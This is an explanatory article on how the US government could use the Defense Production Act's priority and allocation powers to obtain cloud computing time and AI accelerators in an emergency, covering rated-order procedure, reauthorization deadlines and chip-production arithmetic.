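# Government priority access to cloud computing and semiconductors in national emergencies

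## What priority access means and why computing is scarce

Government priority access is a government's legal power to make a supplier fill its orders before those of other customers. In the United States, this power rests mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President put defence-related orders ahead of other business. The European Union has a narrower power, which covers only certain chip plants during a semiconductor crisis. American administrations have used the DPA for weapons, hurricane repairs and ventilators. More recently, lawyers and policy researchers have asked whether the DPA could also secure computing power, meaning time on the machines that cloud companies rent out or the chips inside them.

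Suppose an agency needs the computing power of 25,000 accelerators within a few days. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI systems need. At eight to a server, 25,000 of them fill 3,125 servers. Chips of Nvidia's H100 generation draw up to 700 watts each, so the chips alone need up to 17.5 megawatts, not counting cooling. Enough accelerators exist, but cloud companies have already promised all of them to other customers, in some cases for years ahead, and no factory can make another 25,000 in days. The agency therefore has to wait unless other customers give up some of theirs.

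### Four ways to obtain computing

The agency can try to buy computing at the market price, but a provider can refuse. Once every machine is under contract, offering more money helps only if a current customer gives up its share. Some renters have begun to divide their clusters and sublet the parts, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. But they probably would not sublet enough at once to free 25,000 chips.

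Title III of the DPA adds federal money to this route by letting the President make purchases and purchase commitments to build up industrial capacity. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using Title III to equip a government-owned cloud, and estimates that the several hundred million dollars in the DPA's fund would buy thousands of H100 chips. The chips would still need a building and a power supply, so the plan is better suited to preparing for an emergency than to responding to one.

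When the government demands priority, it still signs a contract and pays. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, points out that nothing in the Act makes a company accept less than fair market value, although he finds it unclear what that phrase means in an emergency. Section 101(a) lets the President require that contracts he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense take priority over any other contract. A contract given this priority is called a rated order, and the supplier must normally accept it and schedule it ahead of unrated work. If the rules cover cloud services, the agency in the example would place a rated order for cloud time on 25,000 accelerators, and the provider would have to decide which customers to move.

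Allocation applies to a whole supply. The same section lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities", so a government might direct every large provider to hold back a tenth of its accelerators for emergency users. Officials, rather than suppliers, would then decide who gets them. Baker describes the wording as "broad, if not breathtaking". He also notes that the executive branch appears not to have used the power since the Korean War, apart from a contingency designation of civil aircraft. Officials allocating cloud capacity would have almost no modern practice to follow.

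Requisition goes furthest because the government takes the property itself, in this case the servers or the data centre. Title II of the original DPA granted this power, but Congress let the title lapse in 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009 (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Baker considers the Act's reputation as a "commandeering" law misleading, though that reputation fits the 1950 text better than the current one.

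One recent dispute falls outside all four. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, unless the company opened its technology to unrestricted military use. Priority access would not have met this demand, because the Pentagon wanted different terms of use. Dodge told AP that no government had ever used the law to dictate a company's terms of service (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026).

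### Cloud services and the making of an accelerator

A cloud provider owns data centres, which are large buildings full of networked computers, and rents out the computers over the internet. Customers send in programs and data and get back results. They can commit for several years, rent by the hour, or pay less for capacity that the provider may take back. The rental covers chips, electricity, cooling, storage and fast links between servers. The links matter for the agency's request because a single large simulation may need thousands of accelerators side by side in one network, while many small independent jobs can run wherever there is room.

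Providers also differ in what they sell. Most focus on multi-year deals in which the customer rents the machines, but according to SemiAnalysis, most of Amazon's AI business is selling tokens, the small units of text that an AI model reads and writes. Customers who buy tokens are not assigned particular machines, because Amazon keeps control of the hardware and many users share it.

Several companies contribute to each accelerator. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits but has no factory to make them. A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by others, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. A memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base (TSMC's method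 is called CoWoS), and other firms build the finished part into servers.

A shortage at any of these steps delays the accelerator, however much the other plants can produce. The chain also depends heavily on other countries. Baker mentions that the United States relies on Taiwan and South Korea for chips, and on a single Dutch company for the extreme ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits.

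### How tight supply is, and who holds it

Nvidia's management said in November 2025 that "the clouds are sold out", a remark cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cloud Capacity Is Sold Out* (2026). Nvidia, as a seller, benefits from saying so, but buyers also found shortages in 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 GPUs or their successor, the H200, half the providers it asked had none left. The agency in the example wants about 390 times as many. Lead times for new clusters of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's next generation, had stretched to June or July, and customers had already booked all the capacity coming online until August or September 2026. These figures are from the first half of the year and don't show how much of the autumn's new capacity is still free.

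The cause lies earlier in the supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that packaging and data-centre power used to hold back construction, and the supply of silicon does now. Capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, is among the scarcest, and memory is also short. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times the wafer capacity of ordinary memory, so each new accelerator leaves less capacity for phones, laptops and other kinds of server.

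SemiAnalysis reports that forecasts of Google's capital spending for 2026 roughly doubled, and the largest cloud providers would spend even more if they could get the chips. This shortage weakens the case for relying on a high bid in an emergency, because over a few days a higher price moves machines from one buyer to another without adding any.

Ordinary processors (CPUs) may have run short too. In Wccftech's *Amazon Tripled Its CPU Servers and Still Ran Out*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis claims that Amazon and Microsoft have sold their entire supply to AI firms, and that Amazon ran out even after tripling its CPU servers within a year. His claims add little independent support because they are spoken comments reported in the trade press, and his firm also supplied most of the numbers above.

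Power is the remaining constraint, and the government has already used the DPA to address it. In March 2026 an executive order gave the Department of Energy direct authority over contract allocation for energy needs under Title I, the part of the Act that contains the priority power. On April 20 the administration issued presidential determinations on areas including grid equipment, natural gas and coal, as the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Trump's DPA Play*. In 2021 Baker had suggested that the government might one day do something similar, using a separate energy provision of the Act to route electricity to server farms. Administrations used that provision during the California energy crisis of 2000–2001.

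By SemiAnalysis's count, Google has secured the most data-centre power of any cloud provider, followed by Amazon. The firm expects Amazon to build the most capacity between 2025 and 2027. Dodge, drawing on work by the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, also describes the chip and cloud layers as increasingly concentrated in a few firms. An agency seeking 25,000 accelerators therefore has only a handful of companies to approach, which makes an order easier to deliver but does not free any machines.

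### What emergency computing would be for

The proposals differ in how urgently the government needs computing and what kind of access would meet that need. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) focuses on continuity. Federal agencies and the armed forces are building AI systems into their work, and an interruption at the data centres that run those systems could put vital functions at risk. The government would then need an immediate replacement for computing it already relied on.

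Baker suggests that the government might prioritise its own access to cloud computing to meet a surge in need during a crisis, and might also reserve general-purpose chip production for national security as companies turn to specialised designs. He would keep the strongest tool, allocation, for events such as armed conflict or an AI breakthrough that gave another country a decisive security advantage. An accident with an AI system differs from a rival's breakthrough, but investigators might well want a large block of computing to reproduce the failure or test a repair.

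Dodge argues that the President could cite cyberattacks on private cloud providers as grounds for a public cloud. He wants a permanent facility that would support research and competition as well as security. A priority order would be a poor substitute if the attack had disabled the provider that received it.

The closest real case for military operations is the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, which concerned access to a model. Epidemic modelling has no comparable case, but giving it priority would fit earlier practice. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) gives the example of a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, which the Department of Health and Human Services placed with General Motors under Title I of the Act in April 2020. The government could plausibly argue that the computers used to forecast where patients will need ventilators should get the same priority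 in a pandemic.

### From the War Powers Acts to the DPA

The priority power dates from the Second World War, when the Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the President put military orders ahead of all deliveries for private customers or for export, compel companies to accept those orders, and allocate materials and facilities to fill them. Accounts of the DPA often trace it to the First War Powers Act of 1941 as well, but that Act instead let the President reorganise the executive branch, make contracts and regulate trade with the enemy. Neenan and Nicastro explain the difference in a note to their history.

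Much of this authority lapsed after 1945. The Truman administration asked for it again when war broke out in Korea in June 1950, and Congress passed the DPA that September. Its seven titles covered priorities, requisition, wages and prices, labour disputes and consumer credit. Four lapsed in 1953. Title I (priorities and allocations), Title III (financial support for production) and Title VII (definitions and general provisions) remain.

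The purposes for which the powers could be used expanded even as the powers themselves shrank. An early definition of national defense, which Schadlow quotes in *Rebooting Defense Production Act*, covered military and atomic energy programmes, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling and space. In 2003 Congress added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems, and in 2009 it added homeland security. The term now also covers emergency preparedness. Dodge bases his argument about cloud computing on the 2003 amendment.

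Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A defence law of December 2025 then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of August 2, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would extend them to December 11, 2026. The stopgap funding act that became law on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*) contains a division with the same title, according to its text in the Congressional Record. If the draft's DPA clause survived unchanged, the priority power will lapse again on December 11 unless Congress acts.

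The President can use that power without declaring a national emergency. Section 101(a), which Levin reproduces in full, requires only that the President consider the contract necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. In practice, the Department of Defense places about 300,000 rated orders a year by Baker's figure, most of them for routine military supply. The common belief that a declaration is required may come partly from Title III, under which a declared emergency allows the government to skip certain findings and notices to Congress.

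Section 101(b) requires the President to make certain findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to national defense, and defense needs must be impossible to meet otherwise. Dodge and the Congressional Research Service, in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), treat these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. But the wording that Baker quotes requires them only for control of the civilian market, and one agency's order for computing time would not obviously amount to that.

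H.R. 7688, a bill analysed by the Congressional Research Service, would limit the priority power to national emergencies or natural disasters declared by the President and public health emergencies determined by the health secretary. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15, 2026. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

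## How a priority-rated order works in United States law

### The two powers in section 101

Section 101(a) of the DPA, now in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, contains both the priority power and the allocation power. The President can require any person he finds capable of the work to accept priority contracts and perform them first. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government can use section 101 to get priority access to a company's machines but not to make an engineer work for it.

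Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991. Before then, the power covered only materials and facilities, so Korean War allocations are a poor precedent for allocating a service such as computing time.

Under section 101(b), the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he makes two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that meeting defense needs in any other way would dislocate normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Congress settled on this limit in June 1953, when it kept the powers for defense production but largely ended them for the civilian market.

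The test has not been hard to meet in practice. In Executive Order 13909 of March 18, 2020, President Trump found in one sentence that protective equipment and ventilators met the criteria. He also let the health secretary add other medical resources and control their distribution in the civilian market. The order describes the threat to hospitals but gives no figures on how scarce the equipment was. A President could presumably make an equally short finding about accelerators. But Section 101(b) mentions only materials, and it is unclear whether the government would need the finding to allocate a service alone. The 2020 order avoided this problem by treating "applicable services" as part of the materials.

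### What counts as national defense

Both powers depend on the definition of national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department office that runs the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), repeats the definition in its latest revision of the DPAS regulation. The definition covers programmes for military and energy production or construction, military or critical-infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers homeland security, critical infrastructure and any emergency preparedness that falls under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law.

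Most emergencies in which people imagine the government needing computing power would fit this list. Replacing machines the armed forces have lost is a military programme, and epidemic forecasting could count as emergency preparedness. An investigation into an AI accident is less certain. If the accident had damaged the electricity grid, officials could describe the work as restoring critical infrastructure. If they only wanted to understand why a model had misbehaved, they would have to stretch the meaning of "homeland security" or find a military connection. General scientific research and economic competition do not appear in the definition.

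### Which department decides

Executive Order 13603 of March 2012 splits the President's powers among seven departments. Six are resource departments, which may prioritise and allocate particular kinds of goods and services. Three are determination departments, which may find in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. This finding makes the programme an "approved program" that can use ratings. Defense and Energy have both roles.

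| Department | What it may prioritise and allocate | Programmes it may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Food, livestock, plant health, and the distribution of farm equipment and fertiliser | None |
| Energy | All forms of energy | Energy production, construction, distribution and use |
| Health and Human Services | Health resources | None |
| Transportation | Civil transportation | None |
| Defense | Water | Military production, military aid to other countries, military stockpiles, space |
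| Commerce | Everything else ("industrial resources") | None |
| Homeland Security | None | All other national defense programmes, including civil defence and continuity of government |

Commerce has jurisdiction over chips and servers, and would have it over cloud services if the DPAS covers them. But Commerce cannot decide by itself that a computing project deserves priority, because one of the three departments that make such determinations has to approve the programme first.

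Commerce rarely places rated orders itself. It has delegated that authority to the five agencies that most often buy industrial goods for approved programmes: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government. Suppose the Department of Health and Human Services needs 25,000 accelerators to forecast an epidemic. Homeland Security would have to approve the programme, because it approves "all other" national defense programmes, a category that includes health emergencies. The Department of Health and Human Services could then authorise priority support and place the rated order itself. The order would still follow Commerce's rules, because accelerators are an industrial resource even when bought for a health purpose.

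An agency outside the five would have to ask Commerce for rating authority and show that its request supports an approved programme. If no existing programme covers its work, it would first have to apply to a determination department, which for most civil emergencies means writing to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security. The regulation sets no faster procedure for emergencies that no approved programme covers.

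### What the order has to contain

Under the DPAS, a rated order has four elements:

- The rating itself, made up of DO or DX and a symbol for the programme. In DO-A1, for example, A1 stands for defence aircraft.
- One or more required delivery dates. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as dates.
- The signature, on paper or in electronic form, of a person with authority to sign rated orders.
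- A statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS.

A letter that only mentions the Defense Production Act is not a rated order, even if a senior official sent it. If the agency needs a quick answer in an emergency, it adds a statement to the order giving the supplier a deadline for responding.

An agency that is already a customer does not need a new contract. It can amend an unrated order to add a rating, and the supplier must give the order preference from the day the amendment arrives. An agency that already rents a few thousand accelerators could protect its access to them by having its existing contract rated, but it would have to order any more it needed.

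### Accepting or refusing

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Those limits are too long for an agency that needs machines within days, but for emergency preparedness the agency may set a much shorter one. It must allow at least six hours if the disaster has already happened and at least twelve if the order is to prepare for an imminent one. A supplier that rejects an order must give its reasons in writing.

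A supplier must generally accept a priority-rated order. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that the supplier does not have to offer the government better terms than other customers get.

A supplier must refuse a rated order as written if it cannot meet the delivery date, or if the order is a DO order that would interfere with a DO or DX order it has already accepted. A new DX order can displace earlier DO orders but not earlier DX orders. When a supplier refuses an order on these grounds, it must tell the agency the earliest date it can deliver and offer to accept the order for that date. The most important rule for a cloud company in 2026 is that it cannot refuse a rated order because it is fully booked with unrated customers.

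The supplier may also refuse on any of five grounds, provided that it treats its customers alike:

- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier produces the item or service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is a private company that makes the item or performs the service itself.
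- Accepting or filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order under the DPA or related laws.

The exemption for a company's own use could matter for computing because some of the largest clusters belong to companies that train their own AI models on them. A company that had never rented out its accelerators could probably refuse a rated order for them. A company that had sold some of that capacity in the past two years would have to accept rated orders up to the amount it had sold. The exemption would therefore protect an AI laboratory that rents out none of its accelerators better than a cloud provider that uses part of its fleet itself.

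### Rescheduling other work

A supplier that accepts a rated order must change its schedule only if it cannot otherwise meet the order's delivery date. In an example from the DPAS, a supplier with a DO order due on June 3 receives a DX order due on July 15. If it can deliver both on time, it does not have to change its schedule. A supplier that cannot otherwise meet a rated order's date must divert goods or services from customers with unrated orders, even when the goods are ready for delivery or the service is already under way.

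All DO orders rank equally, and so do all DX orders. When two accepted orders of the same rank conflict, the supplier gives precedence to the one with the earlier delivery date. If both are due on the same day, it gives precedence to the one it received first.

Suppose a cloud provider has 30,000 suitable accelerators, of which 10,000 are working on an earlier DO order and 20,000 are serving ordinary customers. If the agency places a DO order for 25,000, the provider can free the 20,000, but taking the other 5,000 would interfere with the earlier order. It must reject the requested date and offer the earliest date on which all 25,000 will be available, unless the agency reduces its order. If the new order were rated DX instead, the provider would have to take the other 5,000 from the earlier DO order.

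DX ratings go only to programmes that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense considers to be of the highest national priority. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists DX-A2, for missile and space programmes, as one of the more common DX ratings. A civilian agency's emergency order would almost certainly have a DO rating, which would rank it equally with the hundreds of thousands of military orders that receive one every year. If the armed forces were also buying cloud time under DO ratings, the emergency order would not automatically take priority over theirs.

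If the supplier finds that an order it has accepted will be late, it must immediately tell the agency, explain why and give a new date. If it does this by telephone, it must confirm in writing within one working day.

### Passing the rating to suppliers

Under the flow-down rule, a supplier that needs parts or services from other companies to fill a rated order must order them with the same rating, and its own suppliers must do the same with theirs. In an example from the DPAS, a company making a navigation system under a DO-A3 order must put the DO-A3 rating on its order for the semiconductors inside. The company may instead use parts from its own stock and place a rated order within 90 days to replace them. When ordering maintenance, repairs and operating supplies, it keeps the DO or DX rating but changes the programme symbol to H7.

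Companies may skip the rating on small purchases if they can get timely delivery without it. The limit is $125,000 or half the government's simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is greater. A buyer may also combine parts for government and private customers in one order if it identifies the rated quantities.

A supplier may not use a rating to expand a plant or buy production equipment unless Commerce gives permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists "computers when not used as production items" among the goods that need special authority. This restriction probably matters a good deal for cloud computing. A server maker can pass on a rating for the chips in a government server because the government receives the chips. A cloud provider that rents out computing time keeps its servers, so they look more like production equipment. A rated order for cloud time would therefore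 give the government a claim on the provider's existing machines, but the provider would need separate permission to get priority when buying new ones.

Flow-down also stops at the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security says ratings have no legal authority outside the United States. A special procedure exists for asking the Canadian government for help. In 2024, the Pentagon also had security of supply arrangements with sixteen other countries, under which it may request priority delivery from their companies. These countries include South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are important for memory and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced accelerators, is not among the sixteen.

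### Help from Commerce, and penalties

When an order runs into difficulty, the buyer or the supplier can ask for special priorities assistance. Requests use Form BIS-999 and go first to the agency that placed the order, then to Commerce if the agency cannot solve the problem. Commerce can help find a supplier, settle a conflict between rated orders, or authorise a rating for something that does not normally qualify. The 2024 revision added late deliveries on unrated orders to the list of usual reasons for requesting assistance, so an agency can seek help before its order is rated.

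The applicant must show that its need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. It must also apply early enough for officials to help. Commerce will not help a buyer get a better price, gain a competitive advantage, or escape a supplier's normal terms of business, so an agency could not use this route to get a discount on cloud time or remove a contract clause it disliked.

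When the parties agree on a solution, Commerce sometimes records it in a letter of understanding. If they cannot agree, Commerce can issue a directive telling a company what to do, and a directive normally takes precedence even over DX orders. If several agencies held DO orders during a serious shortage of accelerators, Commerce would probably have to use directives to decide between them.

Commerce can also authorise a contractor to place rated orders before the government has signed the main contract. This could save time with chips that take months to make, but the contractor bears the risk, because the government does not pay the cancellation charges if the main contract is never signed.

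Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime under section 103 of the DPA, with a maximum fine of $10,000 and a maximum prison term of one year. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. The fine alone would not deter a large cloud provider, since 25,000 accelerators earning one dollar an hour each would bring in $10,000 in 24 minutes. Prison, a court order and the loss of government business are probably stronger deterrents. A supplier can ask Commerce for an exception on grounds of exceptional hardship, but it normally has to comply while it waits. If it breaks a contract with another customer to comply, section 707 offers some protection from lawsuits.

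### Allocation orders

Under the DPAS, Commerce may use allocation only when priority ratings cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or when relying on ratings would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. It may not ration goods to consumers, and it must spread the burden so that no company gives up a disproportionate share of its civilian market.

There are three types of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity, such as a tenth of its accelerators, for rated orders that have not yet arrived. An allocation directive makes it take or stop some action, such as ending production of one item in favour of another. An allotment sets the maximum amount of a resource that anyone may use for a given purpose. In a computing shortage, an allotment might limit how many accelerators a company could use to train a new AI model without restricting the rest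 of its business.

Before issuing any of these, Commerce has to prepare a plan that includes the percentage or quantity to allocate, the measure's duration, and its effect on existing rated and unrated orders. Commerce can send an order to a single company or publish one in the *Federal Register* that covers a class of companies. If the plan would control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Commerce secretary also has to make the section 101(b) findings and get the President's approval.

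Baker describes the power as almost unused since the Korean War, but in April 2020 FEMA used it to stop companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves without its approval. This shows that the government can draw up an allocation measure within weeks, though stopping shipments at a port is much simpler than dividing up the computers in a working data centre.

### How often agencies use ratings

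Priority ratings are far more routine. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted over 2.5 million of them in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly 360,000 a year. Most were military. Baker's figure of about 300,000 Pentagon orders a year would be about four-fifths of the yearly total. This share is a rough estimate, because his figure is from an earlier source and may count orders differently.

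The system is therefore well tested for military supply but much less so for civil emergencies. In 2008 GAO reported that the departments in charge of food, health and civil transport lacked policies and guidance for using their priority powers. The Agriculture Department, for example, had authority over food but did not publish a priorities regulation until 2015, so the Pentagon had to rate its orders for combat rations under Commerce's DPAS by special agreement. Agriculture, Energy, Health and Human Services, and Transportation now run their own systems alongside the DPAS.

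Cloud and chip companies may not have given the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) much thought. When the Commerce Department proposed its latest revision of the rules in February 2024, it received no public comments, not even a question about how they would apply to computing. The changes were mostly clarifications, which may explain the lack of comments.

### Expiry and the bill to change Title I

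All of this procedure depends on the Defense Production Act, which Congress has been renewing for months at a time. The act that ended the lapse of autumn 2025 extended it only to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the December defence law then extended it to September. Section 2004 of the stopgap act, unchanged from the Senate draft, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to the final text printed in the Congressional Record. The President has signed that bill, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the priority power remains in force until then.

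Government funding expires on the same day. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an outlook published on October 29, forecasts that Congress will pass a large year-end package, another stopgap that might last until January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two. It also describes a partial government shutdown as possible. The DPA's renewal will probably depend on the same negotiations, since Congress has already put both deadlines in one bill.

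Some related powers would survive a lapse. The protection from lawsuits in section 707, the rules for voluntary agreements between companies and the review of foreign investments have no expiry date. The energy power in section 101(c) effectively has none either, because a separate 1975 law keeps it in force when the rest of the DPA expires. The DPAS also draws on the Selective Service Act of 1948, which would probably let the Pentagon keep giving priority to at least some orders for military goods, but a civilian agency seeking cloud time would have no obvious substitute.

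H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would renew the law and change Title I. Its best-known provision, the restriction to declared emergencies, is in section 101(b), alongside the findings on scarcity. The restriction would apply only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Read literally, the bill would still let an agency place a rated order for computing without a declared emergency.

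The bill would also limit control of the civilian market to one year. The President could extend it by up to 180 days only if he personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential for national defense. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so he would have to consider a contract necessary. The decision would remain his, and a court might be reluctant to question it, even though the new wording sounds stricter. The maximum fine would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, equal to four hours of revenue from the 25,000 accelerators in the earlier example.

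The bill would also let agencies waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies or minerals under Title I. Agencies would first have to consult the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of senior officials who coordinate use of the Act. If accelerators counted as a critical technology, an agency might use this power to shorten the time for accepting an order or to relax the limits on flow-down. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also expand the Act's definition of national defense to give more weight to public health events. That would strengthen the case for an epidemic-forecasting order.

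In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, also offered the same Title I changes in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently as an addition to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to finish that bill when it returned after the November elections, so the changes could pass as part of it even if H.R. 7688 never gets its own vote.

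## Moving a government order forward in chip production

Suppose the agency decides to buy its 25,000 accelerators instead of renting time on them. It places a rated order with an American designer such as Nvidia, or with a server maker that passes the rating on to the designer. The designer has no factory, so it can fill the order only with chips that other companies have finished or are still making.

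Finished chips are the quickest source, because the designer must divert them from unrated customers if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. A designer that sells two million accelerators a year, for example, receives 25,000 about every four and a half days. If the agency took one such batch, each customer behind it would wait about four and a half days longer, and the foundry would not have to change its schedule.

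This is probably the most effective way to use a rating on chips, because it binds an American company that decides who gets each accelerator. It fails if shipments from Asia stop, or if the agency wants more chips than the designer has coming in or needs a chip that nobody makes yet. In those cases the order depends on the factories.

### Why a wafer takes months

A foundry makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, shine light through a mask to print a pattern on it, etch the pattern into the material and clean off the residue. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps and typically about three months to make.

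The wafer returns repeatedly to the same groups of machines, a pattern that *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) calls a re-entrant flow. Wafers in their first week therefore compete with wafers in their last for the same equipment, and much of the three months is spent waiting. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares methods of choosing which wafers to process next. For one group of products, production took about twice as long under the best method as it would with no waiting, and about three times as long under the worst.

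Waiting times also vary, which makes delivery dates hard to predict. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis that uses data from a Bosch plant in Germany, explains that each new product gets a due date equal to its start date plus a target production time, but the actual time is highly uncertain. A rated order must state a delivery date, so a supplier that accepts one for unfinished chips risks missing that date.

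Little's law, a general result about queues, relates the number of wafers in a plant to the time each one takes:

wafers in process = wafers started per month × months in production

A plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one holds about 300,000 unfinished wafers. If the agency's wafers go to the back of the line, all 300,000 are ahead of them. Officials can move the agency's wafers forward, but the plant still finishes only 100,000 a month, so other customers' wafers come out later.

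### How many wafers the order needs

The following calculation is an illustration. A printing machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, at one time. The largest accelerator dies, the pieces of silicon that the plant cuts from a wafer, come close to that size. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

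Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 858-square-millimetre die, the result is 82.4 − 22.8, or about 60 dies.

If 80% of those dies work, each wafer yields 48 good ones. At two dies per accelerator, the agency needs 50,000 good dies, or roughly 1,040 wafers. The answer changes with the assumptions:

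| Change to the assumptions | Wafers needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1,040 |
| One die per accelerator, as in the H100 | 520 |
| Four dies per accelerator | 2,080 |
| Only half the dies work | 1,670 |
| A tenth of the accelerators fail after packaging | 1,160 |

The 1,040-wafer order would take about 1% of a month's starts at a plant that starts 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC reports that its six largest 300-millimetre sites have a combined capacity of more than 13 million wafers as of 2025. If that is a yearly figure, the order would take about 0.1% of a month's capacity at those sites. But the total includes processes dating back more than twenty years, and most of those lines could not make an accelerator.

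A single advanced process is a better comparison. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* estimates that TSMC's newest process, N2, will reach about 90,000 wafer starts a month by the end of its first year. Other estimates run as high as 140,000, and Borecraft warns that the figure is uncertain. The agency's order would be 1.2% of the lower number and 0.7% of the higher one. It would be 2.6% of the maximum for Intel's rival 18A process, which Borecraft puts at about 40,000 wafer starts a month.

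Nvidia's current accelerators use older processes than N2, so these percentages show only the scale of a modern production line. The estimate assumes two large dies per accelerator, as in Nvidia's Blackwell design. The 80% yield is a guess, because foundries and their customers rarely publish yields. But 25,000 accelerators would not be a large order for a leading foundry at any plausible yield.

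### What an expedited lot gains and costs

Wafers usually travel through a plant in lots of 25, so the agency's order would fill about 42 lots. Foundries already sell faster production. Operators move an expedited lot, or "hot lot", to the front of the queue at each machine. For the most urgent lots, which TSMC calls "super hot runs", they may keep machines free until the wafers arrive.

In 2021 TSMC planned such runs for car chips. SemiMedia, an electronics trade site, cited a *Nikkei Asian Review* report that they would cut production time from 40–50 days to 20–25 days or less. Halving the time is plausible if at least half of it is waiting. If an accelerator's production time could also be halved, it would fall from three months to about six weeks. A higher priority could not save much more, because the machines still need time to process each layer.

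Other customers lose the time that the agency gains. Suppose the agency's 1,040 wafers each finish a month and a half early in the plant with 100,000 monthly starts, saving 1,560 wafer-months in total. Spread evenly, that would delay each of the other 98,960 wafers started that month by about half a day. If the plant expedited a fifth of its wafers by the same amount, the rest would each be delayed by about 11 days.

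This calculation understates the cost because it assumes that the plant finishes as many wafers as before. When a machine stands idle waiting for an urgent lot, the plant cannot recover the lost production time. According to SemiMedia's industry sources, super hot runs make equipment less efficient, disrupt the production schedule three months later, raise costs and may reduce yields.

Buyers pay heavily for this service. TrendForce (2024) relayed a Chinese media report that Chinese customers were offering TSMC up to 40% extra for super hot runs. More recently, Zuhair, in *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*, cited a JPMorgan analyst who put the premium at up to 100%. Both figures are second-hand, but they suggest that many wafers in the queue already have some priority. The agency's lots would gain less if the lots ahead of them were also urgent.

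Even at an American plant, an agency with a rated order might still have to pay this premium. The DPAS limits the price to what the supplier charges for comparable unrated orders, and the foundry could argue that the comparable order is one that was also expedited.

The designer may not need expedited lots. If its accelerator accounts for 10,000 wafer starts a month and each wafer takes three months to make, then by Little's law 30,000 of its wafers are in production at any time. The designer could give the agency the chips from the 1,040 wafers nearest completion and deliver to its other customers later. The agency would then wait days or weeks for the wafers, and the foundry would still process every lot in its original order.

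### Memory and packaging

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory. Each stack holds up to a dozen memory chips on top of a logic die that manages the flow of data, according to *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (Deutscher, 2026). Blackwell accelerators use eight stacks each. If every stack holds 12 chips, the agency's order needs 200,000 stacks and 2.4 million memory chips.

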